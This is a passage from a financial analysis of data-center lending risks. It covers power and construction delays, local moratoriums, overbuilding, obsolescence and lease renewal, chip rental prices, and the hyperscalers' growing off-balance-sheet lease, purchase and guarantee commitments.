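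Unrealistic requests still cause delays because engineers have to study them. In early August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue before regulators approved any new ones. The audit may delay good projects at first but help them later if it removes projects that nobody intends to build.

The most widely quoted estimate of delays comes from the research firm Sightline Climate. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the firm found 140 projects, with 16 GW of capacity, that developers planned to finish during the year, and expected 30% to 50% of them to be late. About 11 GW, or 69% of the total, had no visible construction. Given normal building times, a site where work had not begun by late February could hardly open by December, so Sightline's range may be too low, or some developers had started work that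 the firm could not see.

Currence published the same range in July, again with 16 GW due and 11 GW not visibly under construction. The matching figures suggest the two firms used the same data, so Currence's estimate adds little independent support.

The 2025 record is more useful because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Currence found that more than a quarter of the capacity due that year missed its completion date, and that developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. The developer QTS, which publishes the status of its sites, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction, though QTS had committed to finishing it by the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

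Late openings are therefore common, but power is only one cause. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) also blamed shortages of skilled workers and equipment. The cause matters to lenders because a tenant may have accepted the risk of late power but not of construction delays.

### Local opposition and S&P's count

On 23 October 2026, S&P said it had tracked 146 delayed or canceled data-center projects in the United States and linked about three-quarters of them, or roughly 110, to local opposition. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site summarizing Bloomberg's coverage, reported that local governments in 40 states had introduced bans or restrictions. S&P warned that a long delay could entitle a tenant to lower rent or to end its contract, but said the effect on credit ratings had been limited so far.

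Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. When Moody's wrote about it in June, at least 14 states had considered statewide moratoriums, or temporary bans, that year. In mid-July, New York became the first state to impose one, for a year, and 127 other American jurisdictions had similar rules, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Electricity prices are the main complaint. Korolov cited university research projecting that data centers would raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030.

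Moody's saw moratoriums as a way for governments to study the effects of data centers and write better rules. It also expected developers to move to places with fewer restrictions, and Bubny cited Michigan and West Virginia as examples of states that had recently introduced incentives. Moving is fairly cheap before construction starts, but not once a developer has a half-finished building and a construction loan.

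Other counts make the bans look much less important. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by bans at 2.3 GW, or 6% of the 38 GW due to open in 2027. Both findings can be true because S&P counted all local opposition, which can also delay projects through zoning disputes and slow permits. Many bans may also cover places where nobody had planned to build.

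Counts of blocked projects don't show a steady rise either. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks opposition, counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it counted 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that developers had halted $64 billion of planned investment. A cancellation is more serious than a delay, so the problem could have worsened even as the dollar totals fell.

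None of these totals measures credit losses. A developer that cancels before construction loses what it spent on land, planning and deposits, but usually has no large building loan to repay. Judging the risk to lenders would require separating the proposals among S&P's 146 projects that had borrowed little from the sites where lenders had already funded construction. The limited effect on ratings suggests that most belong to the first group, although ratings can be slow to change.

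### Why a shortage can help lenders

The power shortage that threatens unfinished data centers also makes finished ones more valuable. Moody's says that even remote sites are worth more to large technology companies if they can get electricity quickly, be built fast and avoid local opposition.

Rents are some evidence for this. Moody's reported that rents for large leases in northern Virginia rose by $20 to $40 per kilowatt per month, which would be worth $24 million to $48 million a year to the example project. But its owner couldn't collect the increase until the 15-year lease ended, and until then the tenant would benefit from the lower rent.

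Lenders would benefit sooner from a power shortage. If the tenant defaulted during one, the owner could probably find another at the same rent or higher. Scarce power does little to prevent a default, but it can greatly reduce what the lenders lose afterward. This is a strong argument for debt on buildings that already have electricity, but it doesn't apply to buildings still waiting for it.

A bank that lends against both unfinished and finished data centers has a partial hedge, because the delays that hurt its construction loans raise the value of the finished buildings securing its other loans. The hedge works only until the shortage ends, when most of the principal on a loan made today may still be outstanding. If many late projects got power around 2030, they would compete for tenants just as the large group of loans that Hu described needed refinancing.

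### What would settle the question

By early 2027, researchers will be able to compare the 16 GW that developers promised for 2026 with the capacity that opened. That comparison would show how common delays are, but it would also need to include each site's debt, the cause of any delay and who paid the interest. Most leases are private, so outsiders seldom know whether a tenant waived the power requirement or kept a right to cancel.

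If a construction lender lost money on a late site, that would strongly support Moody's warning, especially if the tenant could easily have paid but used its right to leave. The lenders' case would be stronger if most late sites opened in 2027 or 2028 with their tenants still in place and their construction loans repaid on time. Jupiter will provide some of this evidence, as its pipeline is due on 1 February 2027, its campus in 2028 and its loan repayment around the end of 2029.

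## Whether today's data centers will be needed when their leases end

Once a data center has power and a paying tenant, its lenders depend on the lease for repayment. If the lease ends before the loan does, they depend on demand for the building at that point. The second worry that Moody's raised in May 2025, uncertain computing needs, concerns this later period and combines three risks. The industry could build more capacity than customers need, new equipment could need more than a building can provide even while demand for computing keeps rising, and a tenant could leave or insist on a lower rent when its lease ends.

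### Overbuilding

Developers commit to new capacity long before it opens. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), an August press release from the property firm JLL, reported that most tenants then signing leases were taking space due in 2028. Those buildings will open even if demand slows before then.

Vacancy can rise quickly in such a market. Suppose every data center is full and capacity grows by 20% a year, close to the 19% that S&P Global's *More Power, Less Cushion* (2026) gives for North America in 2024 and 2025. If demand growth drops to 5% a year for two years while builders finish what they started, about 23% of capacity will be empty. If construction then stopped and demand went back to growing 20% a year, the market would fill up again in about a year and a half. If demand kept growing at 5%, filling the empty space would take five and a half years, longer than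 most owners' reserves would last.

Rents would probably fall as well. Gordon Dolven, who leads data-center research in the Americas for the property firm CBRE, told Channel Dive that rents and vacancy had been "perfectly inversely correlated" for the last few years. Landlords had more bargaining power than tenants throughout that period, so the correlation doesn't show how far rents would drop in a glut. But JLL says North American rents have risen by nearly 70% since 2020, so a return to the 2020 level would be a fall of about 40%, more than the one-third fall that the example project can survive.

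The first sign of overbuilding may be tenants renting out space they don't need, rather than empty buildings, because tenants have to keep paying for that space. Brokers have already noticed AI start-ups doing something similar with servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The landlords would lose nothing at first, but when the leases ended they would compete with their own tenants for customers.

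### Obsolescence

A rack of ordinary servers used to need 3 to 10 kilowatts and could be cooled with air. CBRE says racks of AI chips now need about 100 kilowatts and closed-loop liquid cooling. The 100 MW in the example project would supply 10,000 racks at 10 kilowatts each, but only 1,000 at 100 kilowatts. Much of the floor would then be bare, but the rent would be no lower because the landlord charges by the kilowatt.

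Cooling is the bigger problem. Converting an air-cooled building to liquid cooling can delay its reopening by more than six months, partly because the equipment is scarce. Over six months, the owner of the example project would lose $90 million of rent and still have to pay its lenders about $60 million. The owner would also have to pay for the conversion, and we found no reliable public average for that cost. CBRE puts the cost of the most demanding new buildings at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt. A conversion should cost far less, since the owner keeps the shell and the grid connection.

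Unlike its cooling, a data center's location can't be changed. JLL found that 77% of the capacity under construction in mid-2026 was in frontier markets such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana, up from 64% at the end of 2025, according to GlobeSt's *North American Data Center Vacancy to Remain Zero for Several Years* (2026). CBRE expects demand to shift toward sites of 25 to 75 MW near users, which suit inference. If CBRE is right, a huge campus in West Texas could be too big and too far from users by the time its first lease ends. CBRE also warns that many tenants in the newer markets are AI-training companies with short operating histories.

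CBRE had already described this shift in its report on the second half of 2025, and the remote share of construction has risen since. So the prediction hasn't come true yet, at least in what developers choose to build, and tenants currently seem to care more about power than distance.

### What a renewal does to the example project

A tenant can leave when its lease ends, even if there is no glut and the building is not outdated. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Data Center Boom Carries Huge Default and Demand Risks* quotes John Medina of Moody's as saying in 2025 that his team often saw renewal risk in data-center deals, because "who knows what the markets or what the world will even be like" when leases come up for renewal. His colleague Ranjini Venkatesan told Nareit that renewal risk would be low in the near term but would increase, and that some of the capacity now being built could become redundant.

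In the example project, rent from a 15-year lease repays the whole loan before the tenant can leave. With a five-year lease, the owner still owes $848 million when it ends. If the tenant then renews at half the rent, the project takes in $90 million a year but owes $121 million in debt service, so its coverage ratio drops from 1.5 to about 0.75.

| Length of first lease | Debt left when it ends | Debt as a share of the building's cost | Total shortfall if the tenant renews at half the rent |
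|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $848 million | 61% | $308 million over ten years |
| 10 years | $495 million | 35% | $154 million over five years |
| 12 years | $317 million | 23% | $92 million over three years |
| 15 years | None | None | None |

An owner that had saved its profits could cover most or all of the $308 million shortfall. During the first five years, the example project earns about $59 million a year more than it owes its lenders, or $296 million in total, and interest on the savings would probably make up the difference. But owners usually want to take their profits as they earn them, so a rule that makes them hold back cash before a lease expires is very valuable to lenders.

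Savings would help less if the loan fell due in the same year as the lease. A new lender that wanted coverage of 1.3 over the remaining ten years would lend only about $486 million against the lower rent. The owner would have to supply the other $362 million, more than the $300 million it first invested, and many owners would hand the building to the existing lender instead.

Suppose also that the tenant will stay only if the owner refits the data center with new cooling. The refit costs $200 million, the invented figure used earlier, and the owner borrows that sum at 7% over ten years. The table compares a project at the end of a five-year lease with one at the end of a 15-year lease.

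| | Yearly debt payment | Coverage at the old rent | Coverage at half the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years, no refit | $121 million | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| After 5 years, with refit | $149 million | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| After 15 years, with refit | $28 million | 6.3 | 3.2 |

The last two rows have the same building, refit and new rent. The project with the short lease defaults, while the one with the longer lease could easily pay for its new cooling even at half the rent.

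Strong demand today can't make up for a short lease. Suppose the shortage lets the owner charge $190 per kilowatt, the top of the 2025 range in northern Virginia, and the owner uses all the extra rent to repay the loan early. When a five-year lease ends, the owner still owes about $572 million. With a ten-year lease at the usual $150, it would owe $495 million at the end. A lender should therefore prefer five more years of rent to a 27% higher rent.

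GlobeSt's *AI Spurs Shorter Data Center Leases, Moody's Warns of Growing Landlord Risk* (2026) reported that hyperscalers were increasingly getting shorter leases. This is a bit surprising, because landlords could use the present shortage of space to demand longer ones, as some have.

Some borrowers want to rely even more on the market after the lease ends. *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025) reports a lender's account of a developer who asked to borrow 150% of a project's construction cost, arguing that the building would be worth more once rent started. For the example project, such a loan would be $2.1 billion. Interest at 7% would use up $147 million of the $180 million annual rent, leaving $33 million a year to repay principal.

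### A real shortage in 2026

Property firms publish the best figures on demand for buildings. Vacancy is the share of finished space without a tenant, and preleasing is the share of unfinished space that tenants have already agreed to lease. CBRE covers the eight largest North American markets, and JLL covers the whole continent. The mid-2025 construction figure comes from GlobeSt's *Data Center Vacancy Hits Record Low Despite Sharp Growth in Development* (2025), a summary of CBRE's report.

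| | Vacancy | Under construction | Committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRE, mid-2025 | 1.6% | 5.2 GW | 74% |
| CBRE, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 7.5 GW | 80% |
| JLL, end of 2025 | Near zero | Over 35 GW | 92% |
| JLL, mid-2026 | 1% | 66 GW | 95% |

Very little data-center space is vacant. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) lists the vacant capacity in each of its eight markets, which totals only about 148 MW, or one and a half times the capacity of the example project. Northern Virginia has less than 11 MW.

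Rents have risen too. CBRE's average asking rent for blocks of 10 MW or more rose 6.7% in the first half of 2026. It rose 14.5% in Atlanta and didn't change in Silicon Valley, where so little space was available that few deals took place. Landlords with large blocks in northern Virginia were asking $160 to $185 per kilowatt. At those rents, coverage for the example project would be between 1.6 and 1.8.

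JLL and CBRE both earn fees from data-center deals, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. Their vacancy figures are more credible because the two firms compete and their numbers roughly agree. S&P Global also found that average utilization rose as capacity grew. The shortage is less severe elsewhere. CBRE's average vacancy rate for the world's 16 largest markets was 6.7% in early 2026, according to World Property Journal's *Global AI Demand Drives Data Center Crunch, Construction Boom*, though that was down from 8.3% a year earlier.

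JLL reported that tenants absorbed 25 GW in the first half of 2026, while CBRE counted about 1.5 GW. JLL covers many more places, but that can't explain the whole gap. The world's 16 largest markets contain only about 16 GW in total, so North America can hardly have opened and filled 25 GW in six months. JLL's figure must include commitments to lease buildings that developers haven't finished.

Those promises don't show whether a lease will last five years or twenty. Hyperscalers own 28 GW of JLL's 66 GW and will occupy it themselves, so they won't lease it from an outside landlord.

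### The scare of early 2025

Investors panicked about falling demand for data centers in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released AI models that gave good answers with much less computing than its American rivals used. If AI companies could do the same work with fewer chips, they might not need all the data centers they had ordered. That March, Microsoft backed out of a $1 billion data-center investment. The bank UBS wrote that Microsoft, which had about $175 billion of lease obligations, had most likely committed to too much.

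In mid-2025, vacancy in CBRE's main markets was at a record low, and tenants had already taken nearly three-quarters of the capacity under construction. That capacity had fallen to about 5,240 MW from a peak of 6,350 MW in late 2024, which gave pessimists about demand some support for a few months. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) listed DeepSeek, tariffs and hyperscalers "walking away from leases" as reasons for uncertainty, but it reported another set of records.

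Moody's also found that year that all the hyperscalers were short of capacity and that major AI labs were limiting how much their customers could use, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Moody’s AI Spending Surge Will Keep Driving Hyperscaler Race*. One cause was the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nvidia estimated that their answers could take more than 100 times as much computing as those of earlier models. Although DeepSeek had reduced the computing needed for each step, reasoning models took many more steps.

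By mid-2026, CBRE counted 7,481 MW of data-center capacity under construction, well above the previous peak. Capital spending by the five hyperscalers was $211 billion in 2024 and was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026. A lender who refused to finance data centers in early 2025 because of DeepSeek would have misjudged demand over the next eighteen months.

However, the episode is only modest evidence about whether tenants will renew. Demand recovered within a few months, so few leases had time to expire. Microsoft's retreat also showed that even one of the strongest tenants will drop projects it no longer wants when it is free to do so, as it is when a lease ends. Moody's had worried about companies building too little as well as too much, since a company that built too little could lose customers to its rivals.

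### Chip rents as an early warning

Companies often rent AI chips for months at a time, so chip rents react to changes in demand much sooner than building rents do. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange such rentals, reports that the price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Until late 2025, most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall sharply as the chip's successor, Blackwell, made computing cheaper. Some customers renewed two- or three-year-old contracts at the original price.

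This helped owners of older buildings, because a tenant that keeps its old chips doesn't need new cooling. Demand was only part of the reason. Memory prices had jumped, and server makers had raised their own prices by even more, so some companies delayed or canceled new clusters of chips, which made the existing ones scarcer.

By November 2026, the signals were mixed. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its prices for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) collected these reports and figures from Ornn, a company that tracks rental deals. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers,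 Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply".

Other measures were still rising. The table combines figures from Parekh, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) and Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch article.

| Chip | Source of price | Period | Change in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
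| B300 | Ornn | Mid-October to late November | Down 24% |
| H200 | Ornn | Early to late November | Down 16% |
| B200 | Ornn | Early to late November | Down about 9% |
| B200 | EconoTimes | October to November | Up 10.9% |
| B200 | Ornn | Three months to early December | Up 40% |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis | Three months to early December | Up 20% |

The B200 figures can be reconciled if the rent peaked in early November and then slipped, since the November average could still be higher than October's. Ornn's head of markets thought the drop was a one-time effect of new American rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. Those rules returned some capacity to the market. The head of General Compute, a small cloud company, estimated it at perhaps 1 GW and didn't think that was enough to cause an extreme glut.

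Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If demand for computing grows more slowly than that, chip rents should fall. A surplus of chips wouldn't necessarily mean a surplus of buildings, because the new chips need somewhere to run. Cheaper chips might help landlords by attracting more tenants.

The example project shows how far chip rents could fall before a tenant would abandon its building. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that customers pay about $40 million a year per megawatt of computing on contracts of three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. The example's tenant pays $1.8 million per megawatt in rent and would spend about $0.6 million on electricity. If it had already bought its chips, it could therefore still cover rent and power if even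 the lowest five-year price fell by roughly three-quarters, though it would also have to pay for staff and repairs.

So a tenant is unlikely to leave while its chips still work and no other space is available. It could still ask for a much lower rent if a nearby building were empty. When the chips wore out, it would also have to decide again whether to stay, because it would need to earn back the price of new ones.

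The low price of long contracts may also suggest that buyers expect the shortage to ease. If the first year of a five-year contract is worth $40 million per megawatt and the yearly average is $18.7 million, the other four years are worth only about $13 million each. But customers who sign long contracts also get a discount for bulk and certainty, some of them signed when prices were lower, and chips lose value as they age, so even this large gap is only weak evidence of what buyers expect.

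### When cheaper computing increases total use

The total amount of computing depends on two things:

computing used = work done × computing needed per unit of work

If each task needs half as much computing, total use rises only if customers ask for more than twice as many tasks. William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that more efficient use of coal had led people to burn more of it, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The paradox has applied to AI so far, but it may not always.

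Falling prices can offset most of the growth in AI use. EconoTimes reported that paid use of large AI models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), rose 79% in November 2026 while the average price fell 39%. Total spending therefore rose by only about 8%, compared with 40% in October.

Landlords care more about electricity and space than about tokens. If the price fell only because AI companies accepted lower profits, each token needed as much computing as before, and computing use rose by 79%. If customers switched to smaller models and computing per token fell as much as the price, computing use rose by only about 9%. Both seem to have happened. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the price drop to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic and to cheaper open-source models.

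Phillips also points out that spending on AI matters more to investors than how much it is used. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. This could hurt landlords even if their buildings stay busy, because tenants pay the rent out of what their customers spend. However, one month of data is too little to establish a trend.

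Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 60-fold a year, and that the work done per watt improves about 40-fold. 龙 summarizes his interview in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Patel attributes most of the gains of the past three years to better models and the rest to better chips. He says improvements to models and chips that would add up to an eightfold gain if engineers made them separately can produce a hundredfold gain if they design everything together.

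If customers had kept doing the same work at the same quality, gains like these would have left most AI data centers unused within a year. Instead, customers moved to more capable models and gave them longer and harder jobs. Patel expects computing to stay scarce because each new generation of models makes more kinds of work worth doing, so demand grows faster than companies can add capacity.

His argument depends on models continuing to improve. If they stopped getting more useful for two years while efficiency kept rising, customers would soon have as much AI as they could use, and cheaper computing would mostly reduce their bills. The same could happen if something other than price limited customers' use, such as a lack of staff to check the models' output. At a 40-fold yearly gain in efficiency, work would have to grow 40-fold each year to keep the same number of megawatts busy.

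### The 2030s

Nobody has comparable evidence about the period when today's leases end. JLL, one of the more optimistic forecasters, expects vacancy to stay near zero through 2028 and rents to keep growing at their recent pace through 2030. Both forecasts end before 2033, when a five-year lease on a building that opens in 2028 will expire.

Longer-term forecasts are closer to guesses. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to need more than 100 GW by 2030. He thinks less than 1% of new computing capacity will be in space in 2030, but more than half in 2040. If he is right, an ordinary data center in Texas could lose its tenant when a 15-year lease ends in 2041, even with enormous demand for computing.

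The investor Howard Marks, quoted by Callanan and Seligson, doubted that lenders were being paid enough for this uncertainty. Some hyperscaler bonds paid investors only about one percentage point more than Treasury bonds for accepting "30 years of technological uncertainty". His concern applies even more to a landlord's loan that outlasts the tenant's lease, because a single building, unlike a hyperscaler, has no other income. JLL expects lenders to make more than $700 billion of long-term data-center loans by early 2029, and they will have to decide how much to rely on rents set in a very tight market.

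Analysts could use lease records to answer much of this question. The most useful table would list each building's debt, the date its tenant can first leave, and how much of the loan will have been repaid by then. Lenders have these figures for their own projects, but nobody publishes them for the whole market. Comparing the power tenants use with the power they rent would reveal unwanted space before it became vacant. Landlords should be able to supply the usage figures, since CBRE says leases increasingly require tenants to pay for at least 60% to 85% of their reserved power. Owners could also publish what it costs to convert a building and how long it stays empty.

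The best test will be whether tenants renew, and at what rent. Five-year leases that began in 2025 will expire in 2030, and Meta can first leave its Hyperion campus in 2033. If tenants in buildings like these renew at two-thirds of their old rent or more, loans like the one in the example will not default, even with short leases. If rents fall by half, many of those loans will default unless a guarantee or the owner's savings cover the shortfall.

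## Whether the tenants can carry their promised payments

A 15-year lease can repay the whole loan on the example project, but only if the tenant pays for all 15 years. Lenders feel safest when the tenant is one of the five largest hyperscalers. By late 2026, those five companies had off-balance-sheet commitments worth more than three times their debt.

### Why a signed lease can be missing from the accounts

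Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability when it takes control of the building, which can be years after it signs. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compared signing such a lease to agreeing to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. A bank deciding on a loan wouldn't count that promise the way it counts a mortgage. The rule makes some sense, because the tenant of an unfinished data center hasn't received anything yet, and the landlord might never finish it.

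In the example project, the tenant promises to pay $2.7 billion in rent over 15 years. When it signs the lease, the promise appears only in a footnote and doesn't add to its recorded debts. When the building opens, the tenant records the present value of the rent as a liability, which is less than $2.7 billion because money due later is worth less than money due now. At an assumed discount rate of 5%, the liability would be about $1.87 billion.

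In February 2026, Moody's added up the lease payments that the five hyperscalers had disclosed. At the end of 2025, they had promised $969 billion before discounting. About $307 billion of this was for leases that had already begun. The other $662 billion, up from $231 billion a year earlier, was for leases that had not yet begun.

Moody's counts leases as debt once they begin, so its measure of the hyperscalers' debt will rise as the buildings open, even if the companies borrow nothing more. It calculated that the $662 billion equaled 113% of their adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. Moody's acknowledged that this percentage overstates the coming increase, because the $662 billion is undiscounted rent, while adjusted debt includes leases at their discounted value. If all the leases were like the one in the example, they would add about 78% to adjusted debt.

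The total also combines commitments with very different start dates and lengths. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Alphabet's footnote for the third quarter of 2025, which covered leases that would start between 2025 and 2031 and run for one to 25 years. Alphabet's unstarted leases had grown from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion in a single quarter.

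David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts behind the February report, told Lichtenberg that the companies hadn't recorded a liability because they hadn't received the buildings yet, not because they had avoided one through clever structuring. The $662 billion is therefore mostly a matter of timing, since it will reach the balance sheets as landlords deliver. He was more critical of a second group of promises, which tenants may not record even after they move in.

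### How a short lease can cover a long commitment

A tenant with an option to renew includes the extra years in its lease liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance of more than 70%. Renewing usually also means replacing the computers, so a company can honestly say it doesn't know whether it will want to renew.

Landlords can't easily finance an expensive building with four years of rent, so the tenant often adds a residual value guarantee against a fall in the building's value. Companies initially record most other guarantees at fair value, but under American accounting rules, a tenant records an expected payment on a guarantee inside a lease only if the lease will probably end.

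Suppose a tenant sees a 60% chance that it will renew its lease and a 40% chance that it will leave. Neither chance is high enough for the tenant to count the associated commitment, so it records neither the renewal years nor the guarantee, even though it will certainly either renew or leave.

The table applies this to the example project, with the same rent and loan under two kinds of lease. Under the second lease, the guarantee covers whatever the owner still owes after four years.

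| | 15-year lease | Four-year lease with guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rent promised, without renewals | $2.7 billion | $720 million |
| Liability the tenant records when the building opens | $1.87 billion | $638 million |
| Loan still owed after four years | $906 million | $906 million |
| Most the tenant could owe under a guarantee | No guarantee | $906 million |
| Guarantee recorded as a liability | No guarantee | None |

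The tenant with the short lease records about a third as much for the same building. It has more freedom, because it could leave after four years and owe nothing more if the building was still worth at least $906 million. But if the building was worth only $500 million, leaving would cost it $406 million. If it renewed at the same rent until year 15, it would pay the same $2.7 billion as the other tenant. The liability it records is correct only if it leaves after four years and owes nothing more.

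### Meta's Louisiana campus

Moody's used Meta's Hyperion campus as an example. Beignet Investor, the vehicle that Meta shares with Blue Owl, owes the campus's debt, which IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) puts at $27.3 billion. Meta's rent for the first four years, starting in 2029, is about $12.3 billion.

Even if the venture could put all of that rent toward principal, the rent would cover only 45% of the debt. Bondholders therefore depend on Meta either to renew or to honor its guarantee. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, and the guaranteed value of about $28 billion falls over time. At the end of 2025, Meta judged that a payment was not probable and recorded no liability for the guarantee.

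The guarantee could also give Meta a reason to renew its lease. Suppose that by 2033 the guaranteed value had fallen to $25 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion (both figures are invented). Leaving would cost Meta $10 billion. Staying for another four years at the same rent would cost $12.3 billion, and Meta would keep the use of the campus. It might well renew even if it needed only part of the space. This incentive to renew is good for the bondholders and is a reason to count more than the first four years of rent as debt.

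Meta's auditor, EY, had to decide whether Meta should include the whole venture in its own accounts. EY called the question "especially challenging" and listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for issues that require particularly difficult judgment. The label suggests that the answer was not obvious, but EY still approved the accounts.

S&P and Moody's disagreed about the guarantee. S&P, which Beignet had hired to analyze the deal, decided in October 2025 that the debt could stay off Meta's balance sheet because Meta had enough freedom to leave. S&P also added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed sum. It said it might change this treatment later.

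Moody's said in February that it might adjust a hyperscaler's debt upward in its own calculations if the recorded lease liability was lower than what the company would probably pay. Gonzales told IFR that the accounting for the Meta deal was "not in line with the expected economics", and that Moody's would consider such deals case by case.

Moody's has the better argument on this point. An appraisal made during a shortage of data centers is a poor guide to what the campus would be worth if Meta left, since Meta would be most likely to leave when it, and perhaps everyone else, had too much space. But the sum is manageable, because adding all $27.3 billion to the five hyperscalers' adjusted debt in mid-2026 would have raised that debt by less than 4%.

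The Moody's opinion doesn't seem to have discouraged more deals of this kind, although IFR's article suggested it could. The hyperscalers' guarantees more than doubled by September.

### From $1.2 trillion to $2.8 trillion

Moody's updated its count in September 2026 to add purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods or services in the future, and guarantees, which include promises to cover someone else's payments. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) reported that AI-related promises outside the five companies' balance sheets had reached about $2.8 trillion, compared with $350 billion in 2023. The breakdown comes from 杨's Wallstreetcn article, *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍*.

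| Promises by the five hyperscalers | 2025 | September 2026 report | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $662 billion | Over $1 trillion | More than half |
| Purchase commitments | $528 billion | $1.57 trillion | About threefold |
| Guarantees | $51 billion | $137 billion | 2.7-fold |
| Total | $1.24 trillion | About $2.8 trillion | 2.3-fold |

Gonzales and his co-author, Alastair Drake, thought the speed of the increase deserved as much attention as the total. Two-thirds of the increase came from purchase commitments. According to Axios, Morgan Stanley found that Google's purchase commitments had risen from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion. If Morgan Stanley and Moody's define these commitments in the same way, Google accounts for about 60% of their increase. This makes the total less alarming, because Google's parent, Alphabet, is one of the strongest borrowers in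 the group.

Many of the purchases are for chips, memory and networking equipment, which the companies will report as capital spending when they buy them. Adding the $1.57 trillion to a forecast of capital spending would therefore count much of that money twice.

Other counts in 2026 were similar, although they included the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. Morgan Stanley found $1.1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun at the five hyperscalers and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at all seven companies. In August, KBRA (2026) put the seven companies' commitments and maximum support for others at about $3.2 trillion, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. The Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion in unstarted leases and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays even if it doesn't use what it ordered (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's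 first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The Fed warned that these undiscounted sums were "not directly comparable" with debt.

The counts agree largely because they rely on the same company filings, so none would include a promise that a company had not disclosed. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said in October that such promises probably exist. According to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026), he explained that a hyperscaler might support a smaller AI company or a large data center without the obligation appearing in its disclosures or in any deal S&P rates. S&P had no estimate of the amount.

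Chipmakers are making similar promises. In August, Nvidia disclosed a conditional guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data center in Ohio that OpenAI is renting from SB Energy, which SoftBank owns. The guarantee mainly covers rent and electricity and takes effect in stages as parts of the site open. At its maximum, it would equal more than three-quarters of the five hyperscalers' combined guarantees. Broadcom has also supported financing for Anthropic's chips.

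### Spending has overtaken cash flow

On 30 November 2026, Moody's compared the companies' spending with their cash flow. The five hyperscalers and CoreWeave had $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the 12 months to June, $156 billion less than the $800 billion that Moody's expected them to invest in 2026 (东方财富网, *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元*, 2026). The actual gap for 2026 may be smaller, because cash flow has been growing and the two figures cover different periods. But Moody's expected them to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, and cash flow would have to grow by over half from $644 billion to cover that.

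Actual results for the first nine months of 2026 show the same change. The column *在座各位AI，都是“垃圾”* (字母榜, 2026) gives figures for the five hyperscalers, collected from foreign news reports. The two approximate figures for 2025 in the table are derived from its growth rates and totals.

| Five hyperscalers, first nine months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from operations | About $421 billion | $543 billion |
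| Capital spending | About $277 billion | $557 billion |
| Cash left after capital spending | $143.5 billion | –$14 billion |
| Share buybacks | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Dividends and buybacks, as a share of operating cash flow | 27.4% | 9.3% |

This was the first time since at least 2011 that the five companies together had spent more on capital projects than they generated in cash from operations. Operating cash flow grew 29% to a record, but capital spending doubled.

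The companies made up much of the difference by cutting share buybacks by $68 billion. They can't cut that much again, because only $13.6 billion of buybacks is left. After dividends and buybacks, they were about $65 billion short over the nine months and had to borrow, sell shares or use cash they had saved. Further cuts would have to come mainly from capital spending.

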